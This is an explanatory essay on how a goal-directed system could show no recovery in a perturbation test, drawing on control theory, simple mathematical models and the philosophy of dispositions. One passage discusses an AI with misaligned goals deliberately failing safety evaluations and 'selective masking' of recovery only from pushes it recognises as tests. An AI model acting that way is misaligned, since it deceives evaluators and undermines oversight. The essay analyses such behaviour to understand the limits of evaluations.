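# Masking recovery from perturbations: how an optimiser could fail a test of goal-directedness

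## What a perturbation test measures and what it means to mask recovery

In a perturbation test, someone pushes a system off its course and watches what it does next. If the system returns to where it was heading, the tester treats this as evidence of a goal, or at least of something that works like one. If it stays where the push left it, the tester concludes that it had no goal, or at least not the one it seemed to be heading for. Laying a twig across an ant's path and watching whether the ant walks round it is a simple test of this kind. Psychologists, ecologists, control engineers and researchers who study AI agents use formal versions.

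A negative result is less trustworthy than it looks, because a system may tend strongly towards a target without visibly recovering. It may correct only after the test has ended, or in steps too small to tell from noise, or it may have had enough in reserve to absorb the perturbation without any visible change. Masking means having the tendency to return to a target while showing little or no sign of recovery. The term doesn't imply intention, since reserves can cause masking without anybody planning it.

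### Flint's definition

In writing on AI alignment, Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps that tendency when something disturbs it on the way. The small set is the target set, and the larger one is the basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems for all the starting states from which the system ends up in the target set. Flint looks at the whole physical system, so when a house is being built, the optimising system includes the bricks as well as the builders. "Optimiser" is a convenient short word for such a system, as long as it doesn't imply a mind. A ball in a valley is a weak example. With a robot that lifts the ball over barriers, the system can withstand more kinds of push, which on Flint's account makes it a stronger example.

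One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program keeps a current estimate x, calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, moves the estimate a small step downhill, and repeats. Someone can use a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the loop is running. Most software would then crash or give a wrong answer, but this program moves back towards 1.414 at the next step and eventually reaches the same figure it would have reached anyway. The target set contains one state, the correct estimate. Flint says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, which is a little too broad. With the step size in his code, an overwrite of −1 sends the estimate to *minus* the square root of two, and a number above about 22 makes each step overshoot further than the last, so the estimate grows in size without limit. But he also says that every basin has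 an edge, and the example works well inside it.

A satellite in orbit does not meet the definition. If it is nudged, it follows a slightly different orbit from then on, with no tendency to return to the old one. An undisturbed orbit is about as steady as a nearly finished calculation, so the two systems are distinguished by how they respond to a push rather than by how steady they are.

Other accounts of goals rely on the same behaviour. Philosophers call it persistence when a system compensates for disturbances on the way to an outcome, and plasticity when it reaches the outcome from different starts or by different routes. Tugby (2024) describes both in *The property of goal-directedness*. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor (roughly Flint's target set) of a system far from equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*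 (2026), a study of lifelike patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, praises Heylighen for grounding goals in mathematics but objects that the far-from-equilibrium condition excludes Lenia, since its patterns have no obvious energy variable.

### A model with one variable

A single number is enough to show what the tester is looking for. Let x be the system's deviation from its target, measured at regular steps:

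x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + noise

Here k is the gain, the fraction of the remaining error that the system removes in each step, and the noise stands for all the small random influences on x. A push adds a large amount to x at one moment. With k = 0.5, the system removes half the error at every step, so after ten steps 0.5¹⁰ of the push is left, about 0.1%. With k = 0, all of the push remains however many steps pass. The noise moves x in both cases, but it does not tend to undo the push.

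Statisticians call this equation a first-order autoregressive process. They usually write the carried-over part, 1 − k, as one parameter, and MATILDA's *Autoregressive models*, an explanatory article from Utrecht University, gives "inertia" as one of its names. A companion article by Hamaker and Hoekstra (2026), *Autoregressive model with displacement*, covers a process that has been moved well outside its usual range, as in a perturbation test. The path it then follows can resemble growth, decline, recovery or adaptation, even if the mechanism that generates it has not changed. A return after a push therefore need not be a special response to the push. In the model, the return follows from the same rule that was already reducing small errors before the push, and the push only makes that rule easier to see.

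Flint's program is nearly an instance of the model. Close to the square root of two, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error (the step size, 0.001, times the curvature of the function at that point, 16). After ten steps, 85% of a small overwrite is still there, and removing 99% of it takes nearly 300 steps. So over ten steps, this clear example of an optimiser looks rather like the satellite. Because the program runs without noise, a tester with a debugger would spot the drift back at once. Enough noise in the loop would prevent that.

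### How the tester gets from a return to a goal

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the tester pushes x by 20. After ten steps, a system with k = 0.5 should be back near zero, give or take a little over 1, while a system with k = 0 should still be near 20, give or take about 3. One trial is enough to tell them apart. If the push is only 2, the systems end up near 0 and near 2 with the same scatter, and one trial tells the tester very little. So the tester has to know how much the variable normally varies, push it well beyond that range, and wait long enough for a system with a plausible gain to recover. Global Tipping Points' *1.6.1.2 Temporal methods* (2023), which concerns ecosystems and climate, notes that the real world often lacks both a well-defined push and a clear moment when the system has regained its equilibrium. Researchers in those fields often measure how strongly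 each value correlates with the one before it instead. In the model that correlation is 1 − k, so a system that corrects slowly has a high value even when nobody pushes it.

The psychologist William Powers designed a more demanding test for finding out what an organism is controlling. In *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995), the tester predicts how far an outside influence should move a variable, then observes how far it does move. If the actual effect is at least ten times smaller than predicted, something must be opposing the influence, and the tester traces that opposition to the organism's own action. The tester then checks whether the opposition depends on the organism's senses, for example by blindfolding a person and seeing whether it stops. This test looks for a variable that moves less than predicted, whereas the simpler test looks for one that returns after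 being displaced.

Interpreting the result then depends on knowing what the perturbation would have done unopposed, which the tester can sometimes measure. In *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation*, a study of a gene circuit in a test tube, the experimenters added extra DNA as a disturbance four hours into the reaction. The circuit's output changed by less than about 1.1-fold with its feedback loop connected and by about 2.7-fold without it. Without the second measurement, the small change could have meant only that the disturbance was weak.

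Powers was confident about negative results too, writing that "If control does not exist, the Test will show that it does not." That may well be true of systems without control, but a tester who sees no recovery does not yet know whether the system is one of them. Concluding that the gain k is zero because x did not return during the test requires assuming that a system with positive gain would have shown recovery, and masking violates that assumption.

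### Delay, spreading and pre-absorption

Delay means starting the correction after the test window (the time during which the tester watches) has closed. Flint imagines someone removing some walls from a building site at night, and the builders putting up new ones the next day. A tester who leaves at dawn records the damage but no repairs. In the model, k is zero until the window closes and positive afterwards.

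Spreading means making each correction too small to tell from noise. Suppose a household pays £600 for a boiler repair and makes it up by spending £10 less each week for sixty weeks. Its weekly spending normally varies by £40 in either direction, so neither a single week's spending nor a month of bank statements would show whether it was saving. In the model, this corresponds to a very small k.

Pre-absorption works before any correction is due. It relies on slack, meaning spare capacity, stock, time or tolerance that lets a system take a push without an immediate response. If a baker keeps two weeks of flour in the storeroom and one delivery fails to arrive, the number of loaves customers see on the shelf does not change. In the model, slack absorbs most of the push before it reaches x, leaving hardly any deviation for k to act on.

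After delay or spreading, the watched variable stays where the push put it, and the system resembles the satellite. After pre-absorption, the variable has barely moved, and the tester may decide that the push was too weak or that the system is inert, like a rock. Powers' procedure handles the baker better than the simple test does, because a tester who knows how much flour went missing can work out that the shelves should have emptied. The tester can then look for the corrective output, which is whatever the system does or uses up to hold the variable steady against a push. For the baker, that is the drop in storeroom stock and the larger order the following week.

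Whether a system masks recovery also depends on the observer, their instruments, and how long they watch. For example, the builders hide nothing from a tester who stays until noon, and a household accountant with two years of records would find the £10.

### Four reasons for seeing no return

When a system fails a perturbation test, it is often because it has no goal of the kind the tester has in mind. Satellites and billiard balls, for example, have no tendency to recover that could be masked.

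A system may also have a goal but be unable to return to it. The perturbation may have pushed it out of its basin, as a large enough overwrite does to Flint's program, or the task may be too hard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids towards a goal square. The model picked the best move less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. It would be unreasonable to infer that the model cared less about the goal in harder grids, and the paper warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. When models could see only part of the grid, even leading ones doubled back pointlessly, and the researchers found it difficult to tell which of the two explained the failure.

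Saving effort can also mask recovery, because a system that takes into account the effort of correction will leave some errors uncorrected. De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre (2022), in *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online*, asked fourteen people to reach for a target 30 cm wide while a robotic handle sometimes pushed the hand sideways with a force of 9 newtons. On some trials the target shrank to 2.5 cm in mid-reach. People let the push carry their hands further off line when the target stayed wide. A hand that lands 10 cm from the middle of a wide target is still in the target set, so some of what looks like weak recovery comes from the tester's wrong guess about where the target lies. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* describes a clearer case. People had the goal throughout, but they corrected almost fully for a push when they were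 sure where the target was and only partly when they were not. The partial correction did not hurt their overall performance. Any masking here is a by-product and doesn't require the system to know it is being tested.

Deliberate masking does require that knowledge, or at least a suspicion. Arghal and colleagues mention that an AI system with misaligned goals might fail a safety-relevant evaluation because failing is useful to it. They give this as a reason to look inside models as well as at behaviour, but their grid experiment does not test for it. A system masks selectively if it masks its recovery only from pushes it takes to be tests and recovers openly from the rest.

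All four can look the same to a tester with one short record. When nothing else is known, thrift seems a better first guess than deliberate masking, because it requires only a penalty for correcting, not a model of the tester or a reason to mislead.

### A wrong definition and a misleading test

A masked optimiser often does not refute Flint's definition, because the definition concerns a tendency, which can exist even if nobody waits long enough to see it. A system with k = 0.01 still carries 90% of the push after ten steps, so a ten-step test in moderate noise will probably find no goal. After five hundred steps, less than 1% of the push is left. The system satisfies the definition but fails the test because the test is too short.

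Showing that the definition itself is wrong would require either a system that there is good reason to call an optimiser although it has no tendency to return, however long anyone watches, or a system that has this tendency but plainly is not optimising anything. A tester's failure to see recovery does not establish that a system is of either kind.

Every real test stops at some point. Arghal and colleagues ended each run once the agent had used one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route needed, to weed out runs in which it was stuck going back and forth. This rule is sensible, but it also fails any agent that would have reached the goal by a longer route. Flint considers a time limit too, because every physical system eventually runs down. He suggests that one could call something an optimising system if it tends towards its target set "up to time T". This T is how long the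 tendency has to last, which can be very different from how long a test observes the system.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) would cast doubt on the whole distinction. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attributing it to a system only tells us how well some formal model fits that system. This is a serious worry for a language model, because the tester has to guess the variable, the target and the scale of the noise. It is less serious for the one-variable model, because once someone has fixed x and the target, k has a definite value that a test can get wrong.

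## The philosophical argument: having a goal without showing recovery

If a system has a tendency it doesn't show, something other than its visible behaviour must make it true that it has that tendency. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what that could be, first for goals and later for ordinary properties such as fragility, mostly without noticing the overlap. Tugby compares the two debates and finds nearly the same counterexamples in both.

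### Goals as patterns of behaviour

By the middle of the twentieth century, thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles had led philosophers to seek an account of goals that covered machines as well as animals and their organs. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow offered an early account that tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which the effects of a system's action return to it as input and restrain what it does next. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) developed other versions, and Nagel called the approach the system-property theory.

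On this theory, a system has a goal because of its present organisation, whatever its history. Even its designer's intentions don't determine its goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to be directed at killing innocent people although its designer never intended that. The theory was also meant to be reductive, explaining goals without using words like "purpose" or "intention".

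The argument relies mainly on two properties, persistence and plasticity. In Tugby's summary, a persistent system need only compensate for disturbances within a certain range, where a disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon shows persistence when it changes course to follow a fleeing vole, and plasticity because it will head for the vole from anywhere in the field.

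The baker's two weeks of flour cover a missed delivery. Under the definition of a disturbance, the missed delivery counts as one only if drawing on the storeroom is a compensating change. If it isn't, the full shelves are no evidence for or against persistence.

### The cat at the mousehole

Observers can see persistence and plasticity only in systems that at least sometimes reach their goals. Lowell Nissen complained that Braithwaite and others had produced "trial and success" theories, which don't allow for goals that a system never reaches. Such goals are fairly common, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues had themselves described machines with undamped feedback, which can overshoot the target repeatedly and never recover.

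Israel Scheffler (1963) considered dropping the requirement that the system reach its goal. He imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the cat can have a goal without catching anything, it is hard to say why that goal is a mouse and not a bird, since the crouching fits both. Appealing to what the cat intends would settle the question, but the theory was supposed to explain notions like intention.

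The usual repair is to talk about what the cat would have done. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have gone after it, and would have kept going if the mouse had run. Sommerhoff had already defined his central terms this way, and Nagel slipped into it when discussing how the body regulates its water.

A perturbation test relies on a conditional of this sort. The tester pushes the system, which makes the "if" part true, and watches for the "then" part. So if having a goal is just a matter of the conditional being true, a system that would not return when pushed has no goal, and so nothing to mask. A system that delays its return or spreads it out over time still returns, which is consistent with that conclusion. The counterexamples below concern a harder case, in which the system would not return under the test however long the tester stayed.

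### Finks and antidotes

A disposition, such as fragility or solubility, is a property that concerns what a thing would do. On the simplest analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through it when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin (1994) found a counterexample by imagining a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, yet no current would flow if one did. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition at the moment a test would have revealed it.

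Tugby constructs a fink for the cat. Suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would then not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Nissen had published examples with the same structure in 1981, thirteen years before Martin. In one, a man wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, someone means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at the first attempt.

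A tester who watches the man walk away from the door and decides that he has no goal of opening it is right, although he did have that goal a minute ago. It would be odd to call this masking, because the man no longer has a tendency that could be masked. Flint's definition requires the tendency to survive disturbance, and this one did not, so the man was at best a weak optimiser for opening the door. Finks are more troubling if the tendency returns after the tester leaves.

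David Lewis (1997) thought he could repair the analysis. He noticed that finks generally work by changing an intrinsic property of the object, meaning a property that it has in itself whatever its surroundings. The property they change is the causal base of the disposition, such as the free electrons in a wire. Lewis therefore held the base fixed. Slightly simplified, his proposal is that an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if:

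- it has some intrinsic property B, and
- if the stimulus occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response.

A wire that kept its free electrons would conduct, so Martin's wire counts as live. Likewise, if a mouse had appeared and the cat had kept the relevant psychological and physical properties, the cat would have caught it. The salmon no longer matters, because it works by changing the cat's mind, and this conditional holds the relevant psychological properties fixed.

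An antidote defeats this repair because it prevents the response without changing the disposition's intrinsic base. Alexander Bird (1998) used the example of a uranium pile above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods lowered into the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. The uranium keeps every intrinsic property that Lewis's condition requires, but the condition still fails, so his account implies that the pile was not disposed to react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass protected by packing material, which Mark Johnston calls a "masker".

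Lewis replied that we can say the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but deny that it is disposed to break when struck as it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to reconcile with his view that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two glasses alike in themselves must have the same ones. An identical glass unprotected on a table is plainly disposed to break when struck, so the glass in the box must be too.

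Antidotes are closer to masking than finks are, because an antidote leaves the tendency in place and blocks only its effect. A tester who pushes the system and doesn't see it return has learned only that the system and its surroundings together don't return. The system itself may still have the tendency to return.

### Mimics, and the risk of finding too many goals

A mimic produces the usual effect of a disposition in an object that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man within earshot who hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a shopping trolley might seem to recover in a perturbation test because an attendant wheels it back whenever it is pushed out of its bay. The trolley itself has no tendency to return, although the trolley and the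 attendant together do.

Scheffler's cat raises the same difficulty for goals. While waiting for a mouse, the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the conditional analysis implies that it had the goal of getting cream even then. Douglas Ehring (1984) described a bird of prey that tries to kill but systematically misses its mark and only wounds its victims. Anyone judging by its actual or hypothetical behaviour would say that it aims to wound. Tugby observes that the example can also involve an antidote, if the prey casts odd shadows that disorientate the bird.

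Mimics matter here because an account broad enough to include masked goals may also include goals that don't exist. Andrew Woodfield (1976) considered adding a proviso that the system would have reached its goal if there had been no obstacles. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, but if an obstacle is defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso becomes trivial, because any outcome would occur unless something prevented it. Even a satellite "would return" to its old orbit after a nudge if the laws of motion counted as an obstacle. Someone who suspects masking therefore has to identify what is masking the goal and be able to describe it without mentioning the missing recovery.

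### When the blocker is part of the system

Packing material and boron rods are separate from the things whose dispositions they block, but a system that masks its own recovery contains the blocker. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system still has the disposition to recover.

Some philosophers hold that a person follows the rule for addition because she is disposed to give correct answers, even if distraction or poor memory sometimes prevents her. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) accept that she can keep this disposition when a sudden loud noise prevents a correct answer, since the noise comes from outside her, but not when the cause is her own poor memory.

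They argue from cases in which moving the boundary of an object changes whether it has a disposition. Uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down. So is the combination of uranium and raised boron rods, if one ignores the fail-safe mechanism that would drop the rods. But the combination of uranium, rods and a working fail-safe is not. Similarly, Joon is lactose intolerant, and the enzyme lactase acts as an antidote when he adds it to his milk. Jim isn't lactose intolerant, because his body makes its own lactase, and nobody would call him a lactose-intolerant man with a built-in antidote.

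Michael Fara proposed an exception for temporary blockers. Someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons may avoid it by drinking milk first. Fara thinks this person is still disposed to get the ache, though an operation with the same effect would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird doubt the example, partly because milk inside a person may not be part of that person. But they accept the exception for the sake of argument and restrict their claim to blockers that are internal and relatively permanent.

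Randolph Clarke argued the opposite in *Intrinsic finks* (2008). One of his examples, which Kittle (2015) recounts, is a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength only when he touches a heavy object. He still has a strong man's muscles, and the new property has the same effect as an outside fink. If an outside fink leaves a disposition in place until the test, it seems arbitrary to say that an inside one doesn't.

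Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, adds an argument about a robot called Batfink. It carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, but a built-in modulator disconnects the battery on contact. If someone detaches the modulator and changes nothing else, Batfink can electrocute people. The only difference is the absence of the modulator, and Tugby doubts that an absence can give a thing a new power, so he infers that Batfink had the disposition to electrocute all along. He concludes that an object has a disposition with an internal fink if it has a part that we would ordinarily take to confer the disposition, and if someone could remove the fink without making any other positive change to the object.

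Sungho Choi had argued that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has a microstructure like that of metals that rust, and only the oxide skin it forms protects it, but nobody thinks it is disposed to rust. A brick isn't disposed to roll either, although one could think of it as a sphere with obstructive corners. Tugby's conditions deal with both examples. Aluminium forms its skin by nature, so it couldn't lose that behaviour without becoming another substance. And a brick doesn't have a spherical part in any ordinary sense. Kittle tried to separate the cases by other means, but Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replied that Kittle had not succeeded.

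Batfink is built rather like the reactor with its fail-safe, yet the two sides give opposite verdicts. This suggests that they disagree more about which description of such machines matters than about what the machines do. Handfield and Bird consider what the whole machine would do as it stands, while Tugby considers what its parts are equipped to do.

Another of Choi's examples may explain why both views are tempting. A triangle that would turn into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners is still a triangle beforehand. He and Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, conclude that an object can have a property like shape despite an internal fink, but cannot have a disposition alongside one. So if having a goal means containing a certain mechanism, a goal is like a shape, and the system can still have it while blocking it from within. If having a goal means that the system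 would return after a perturbation, a goal is like fragility, and a lasting internal blocker that hides the goal also removes it.

Much of this matters less for masking than it first seems to. An oven might have a permanent switch that cuts off its heating element whenever the door is open. Someone who opens the door and lets the temperature drop by 30 degrees will see no recovery while it stays open. Because the switch is part of the oven, on Handfield and Bird's view the oven is not disposed to reheat with its door open. But it reheats as soon as the door closes, and it corrects for a cold dish or a draught. On either view the oven tends towards its set temperature, and the tester has chosen the one condition in which this doesn't show.

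The philosophers disagree most sharply about an oven with a switch that permanently stops every correction. Tugby could say that the oven still has the disposition, because the thermostat is intact and the switch is removable. For a perturbation test, Handfield and Bird seem to have the stronger position. An oven that never returns to its set temperature under any circumstances is not an optimiser, even if it contains a part that would be an optimiser elsewhere. Masking requires the system to recover eventually, or to recover from some pushes.

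### Counting cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions suits the oven well. On their account, a thing is disposed to give a response in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold. A case is a scenario specified in every causally relevant detail. A packed glass is still fragile because it would break in enough of the possible cases where it is struck, most of which involve no packing. Unlike yes-or-no conditionals, the account also allows for degrees of fragility, since one glass may break in more cases than another.

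On this account, a tester who only opens the oven door has made a sampling error. The oven returns to its set temperature after most kinds of cooling, but every trial happened to use one of the exceptions. The remedy is to vary the pushes more, which is practical advice of a kind missing from the other proposals. If the system can recognise tests, more variety will help only if it includes pushes that the system doesn't recognise as tests.

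The word "proportion" is hard to make precise here. There are infinitely many ways to cool an oven, and mathematically there are as many temperature drops between 0 and 1 degree as between 0 and 100. Counting therefore can't show what share of the cases the oven handles, and someone has to decide how much weight each kind of case gets. A cook might weight them by how often they happen in a kitchen, and a safety inspector by how much damage they could do, so the two could reasonably disagree about the same oven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection and adds that the weights are supposed to depend on context and on how close each case is to actuality. Manley and Wasserman did not give a general rule for when a proportion is suitable.

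### Goals as powers

A more radical response is to stop defining goals by conditionals. Realists about dispositions hold that they are real features of things, which they often call "powers", and that what a thing would do follows from its powers. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a power that complex systems have and can exercise from different starting points and despite obstacles. On this view, a power is directed at its effect whether or not the effect ever happens. The cat at the silent mousehole can therefore have the goal of catching a mouse even if it never catches one, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet.

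Realists differ over what the directedness is. Some compare it to how a thought can be about something that doesn't exist; others treat it as a relation between properties, or as a basic fact about ends that needs no further analysis. Tugby does not choose among these accounts in this paper. He concedes that the view may not easily account for goals that are impossible to achieve. And if only a little persistence and plasticity is required, almost every power would count as a goal.

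Realism explains how a negative result can be wrong, but it is much less useful for finding out when one is. The cat presumably has a power to pursue mice and a power to pursue cream, and it remains unclear which of them its crouching expresses. Handfield and Bird call a closely related difficulty the privileging problem. They imagine Saul, who understands addition but has a bad memory, and who answers 456 when asked for 189 plus 277. If a person can have opposed dispositions, Saul is disposed to answer 466, which is correct, and also disposed to answer 456. Something has to make the first disposition the one that reflects the rule he is following. A masked optimiser would likewise have one power to return and another to stay put, and anyone who says the first reflects its real goal needs a reason that doesn't assume the answer. Handfield and Bird think that such a reason may exist, perhaps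 in facts about evolution or the structure of the brain, but that defenders of opposed dispositions had not yet begun to look for it.

### The super-spartans

The best-known philosophical thought experiment about suppressed behaviour comes from Putnam (1965). *Brains and Behavior* argues against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" whose adults have trained themselves for years, for ideological reasons, to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They will mention in a pleasant, even voice that they are in agony. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and hiding it takes a great effort of will.

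A behaviourist might answer that the children still wince, and that this is enough to connect pain with behaviour. Putnam then supposes that after millions of years the children are born already sharing the adults' beliefs and self-control. A behaviourist could still point out that the adults report their pain, so Putnam describes the "X-world", where people have given up even that and pretend not to know the word "pain". They feel pain and know that they do. Putnam says that if this story doesn't contradict itself, behaviourism is false. He argues that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects." Doctors who discovered the polio virus could find that a patient with all the usual symptoms did not have polio, because the word had always stood for whatever disease normally caused the symptoms. Similarly, pain normally causes wincing, so it cannot simply be wincing.

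The behaviourist's best reply is probably that the super-spartans do have the disposition to wince, but their training masks it. Putnam's story gives this some support, since a super-spartan who is converted to our way of life shows pain normally and says that it hurts no more than before. But the training is internal and lifelong, so Handfield and Bird's argument would count against the unconverted having any such disposition. And to explain the masking, the behaviourist has to mention beliefs about disgrace and an effort of will, which are the mental terms he had promised to do without.

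The behaviourist can also object that nobody could ever tell an X-worlder from a person who feels no pain. Putnam replies that nobody could tell *by outward behaviour alone*. Scientists might find that human brains emit waves that can be decoded into the thinker's unspoken thoughts in plain English. If they then picked up the same kind of waves from X-worlders, and these were full of complaints about pain, it would be very hard to believe that this was a coincidence. Putnam allows that later evidence could overturn the finding, such as a second set of waves in which the X-worlders congratulate themselves on having faked the first. So there can be evidence for or against masking even when the masked behaviour is missing.

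The comparison with goals is imperfect, because a goal is more closely connected with action than a pain is. A person feels a pain at a particular time, and it's easy to believe that the pain is there whatever she does about it. A goal that has never affected what a system does, and never would, is much harder to make sense of than a pain that nobody shows.

Even where the comparison holds, Putnam's argument shows only that masking is possible. Behaviourists had made a claim about what "pain" means, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that sort. But super-spartans are imaginary, so we can't learn from them how many real systems mask anything or how difficult masking is. Putnam mentions the years of training and the effort of will, but he can stipulate as much willpower as his example needs, whereas a real system has to acquire the means of masking.

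## Mathematical models of late and gradual correction

Putnam's super-spartans needed years of training to hide their pain, but a system can hide its recovery with much less, as a little arithmetic shows. The systems below follow fixed rules that take no account of any tester. Several of these rules are the cheapest way of doing a job, so engineers and shopkeepers have ordinary reasons to use them.

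### Goals with a deadline

Suppose a system has to be at its target at step 1,000, and its position before then does not matter. A tester pushes it 20 units away from the target at step 0. The system can move at most 2 units per step, so it needs ten steps to get back and can wait until step 990 to start. If it does, a tester who watches for 500 steps sees it stay where the push left it.

Repeating the test doesn't help, because until step 990 this system behaves just like one with no goal (k = 0 in the one-variable model). The system needs P/2 steps to undo a push of size P, so it can wait until step 1,000 − P/2. A larger push therefore helps only if P is more than 1,000, which brings that step inside a 500-step window. A tester who knew the deadline could push later. After a push of 20 at step 985, the system would have to start correcting within five steps.

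Noise makes waiting riskier. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added at every step and nothing opposes it, the deviation typically drifts by about 31 units in 990 steps, and the last ten steps will often be too few to correct it. A system that starts correcting at step 950 can remove up to 100 units, which is enough in more than 99% of runs, and it still starts 450 steps after the tester has gone. Noise also gives the system a reason to wait, because even if it corrected the push at once, it would have to correct the accumulated noise later.

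Whether waiting is the best plan depends on how effort grows with the size of a correction. If effort rises with the square of the size, ten corrections of 2 units take a total effort of 10 × 2² = 40, while a thousand corrections of 0.02 take 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4. In that case, although a deadline allows the system to wait, the plan that takes the least effort is to remove 0.02 at every step, which undoes half the push by step 500.

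All this assumes that the goal is to reach a state rather than to keep one. In *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, Leaf, Adams and colleagues (2023) call the first an achievement goal and the second a maintenance goal. They argue that the usual measures of resilience suit only maintenance goals, because they compare performance after a perturbation with a baseline and calculate how much of the loss the system regains. In their example, a delivery vehicle on its way home drops its empty containers to climb a slope and lets air out of its tyres to get off a patch of sand. If it gets home, it has achieved its goal, even though it never recovers the containers. Someone who tested it by tracking its load would find a permanent loss.

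Leaf and colleagues' own measure of efficiency is (T − t)/T, where t is the time a system takes to reach its goal with some required probability and T is the time limit the tester allows. Efficiency is zero if the system doesn't reach its goal in time. They point out that this measure may fail to separate two algorithms when T is small. With a limit of 500 steps, the deadline system and a satellite both score zero. If the limit is raised to 2,000, the deadline system scores 0.5 and the satellite still scores zero.

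One of their case studies shows that a program can reach its goal late without having waited. Two programs steer a simulated robot out of a maze. One plans the shortest route but has little memory for planning. The other uses Trémaux's method, exploring corridors and keeping track of the junctions it has passed. When obstacles block the usual way to both exits and a door opens elsewhere, the Trémaux robot gets out in 31 steps and the planner never gets out. A tester who records only arrivals cannot tell them apart for the first 30 steps, although the Trémaux robot has been searching the whole time.

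A system with a maintenance goal has less room to delay correction, because every step it spends away from the target counts as a partial failure. It still waits if each correction carries a penalty of its own.

### Deadbands

A deadband is a range around the target within which a system makes no correction. A heating system set to 20 degrees, for example, might do nothing until the room cools to 19. In the simplest model, the deviation x takes random steps of size σ, up or down, while it is between −d and d. When it reaches either edge, the system moves it back to zero in one go.

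How long does a tester have to wait for the first correction? Because each step is as likely to go up as down, the average value of x² grows by σ² per step. It begins at x₀², where x₀ is the deviation just after the push, and it has reached d² when the system responds. The expected number of steps is therefore

(d² − x₀²) / σ²

With d = 5, x₀ = 3 and σ = 0.1, this is (25 − 9)/0.01, or 1,600 steps. Without the push, the system would have started from zero and the figure would have been 2,500. On average, then, the system responds to the push by making its next correction 900 steps earlier.

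Half of all runs reach an edge before about step 870. The average is higher because some runs wander back through the middle first. About 5% of runs make a correction within a 100-step window. In one run out of five, the deviation crosses the whole band to the far edge at −5, so the first correction is upwards, in the same direction as the push. A tester looking for movement against the push might count this as evidence that the system had no goal.

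A correction is obvious when it happens, because x jumps by 5 when its ordinary steps are 0.1. The tester needs no statistics to detect it but must be watching at the time. About 35 runs of 100 steps give an 80% chance of seeing at least one correction. A bigger push requires much less observation. If it moves x to 4.9, the expected wait falls to 99 steps, and if it moves x to 6, the system responds at once.

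The formula assumes that only noise moves x inside the band. A weak pull towards the centre lengthens the wait, and a push away from it shortens the wait. If the step sizes follow a bell curve instead of always being exactly σ, x usually lands a little beyond the edge when it leaves the band, and the average wait in this example is about 4% longer.

If every value between −5 and 5 is equally good, a deadband over that range is equivalent to the wide target in the reaching experiment, where a hand 10 cm from the middle was still on target. A system inside the deadband then has nothing to recover from. But a system may also have a deadband when zero is the best value and every deviation does some harm, because correcting a deviation has drawbacks too.

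### Why ordinary controllers wait

Control engineers often want to keep a variable near its target with as few corrections as possible. They can correct at regular intervals, whatever the deviation, or only when the deviation reaches a threshold. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared these two methods for a variable that drifts at random, as in the deadband model. At the same average rate of correction, correcting at a threshold gave a third of the variance of correcting at regular intervals.

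In the deadband example, with d = 5 and σ = 0.1, the system makes a correction every 2,500 steps on average. If it instead made one exactly every 2,500 steps, the expected squared deviation would climb steadily from 0 to 25 between corrections, averaging 12.5. With the threshold, x is most often near zero and always stays within 5 of it, and the average squared deviation is d²/6, or about 4.2. The threshold does better because a fixed schedule makes some corrections when the deviation is already small and leaves large deviations uncorrected until the next scheduled time.

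In that comparison, both methods return x to zero instantly. The threshold had a larger advantage, a factor of about 4.7, over a more conventional clocked controller, which applies a constant correction between ticks. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to systems with noisy measurements and limited control effort. It also proves that, for a single variable of this kind, no other event-triggered controller does better at the same average rate. Engineers therefore have good reason, unrelated to perturbation tests, to build systems that ignore most small pushes.

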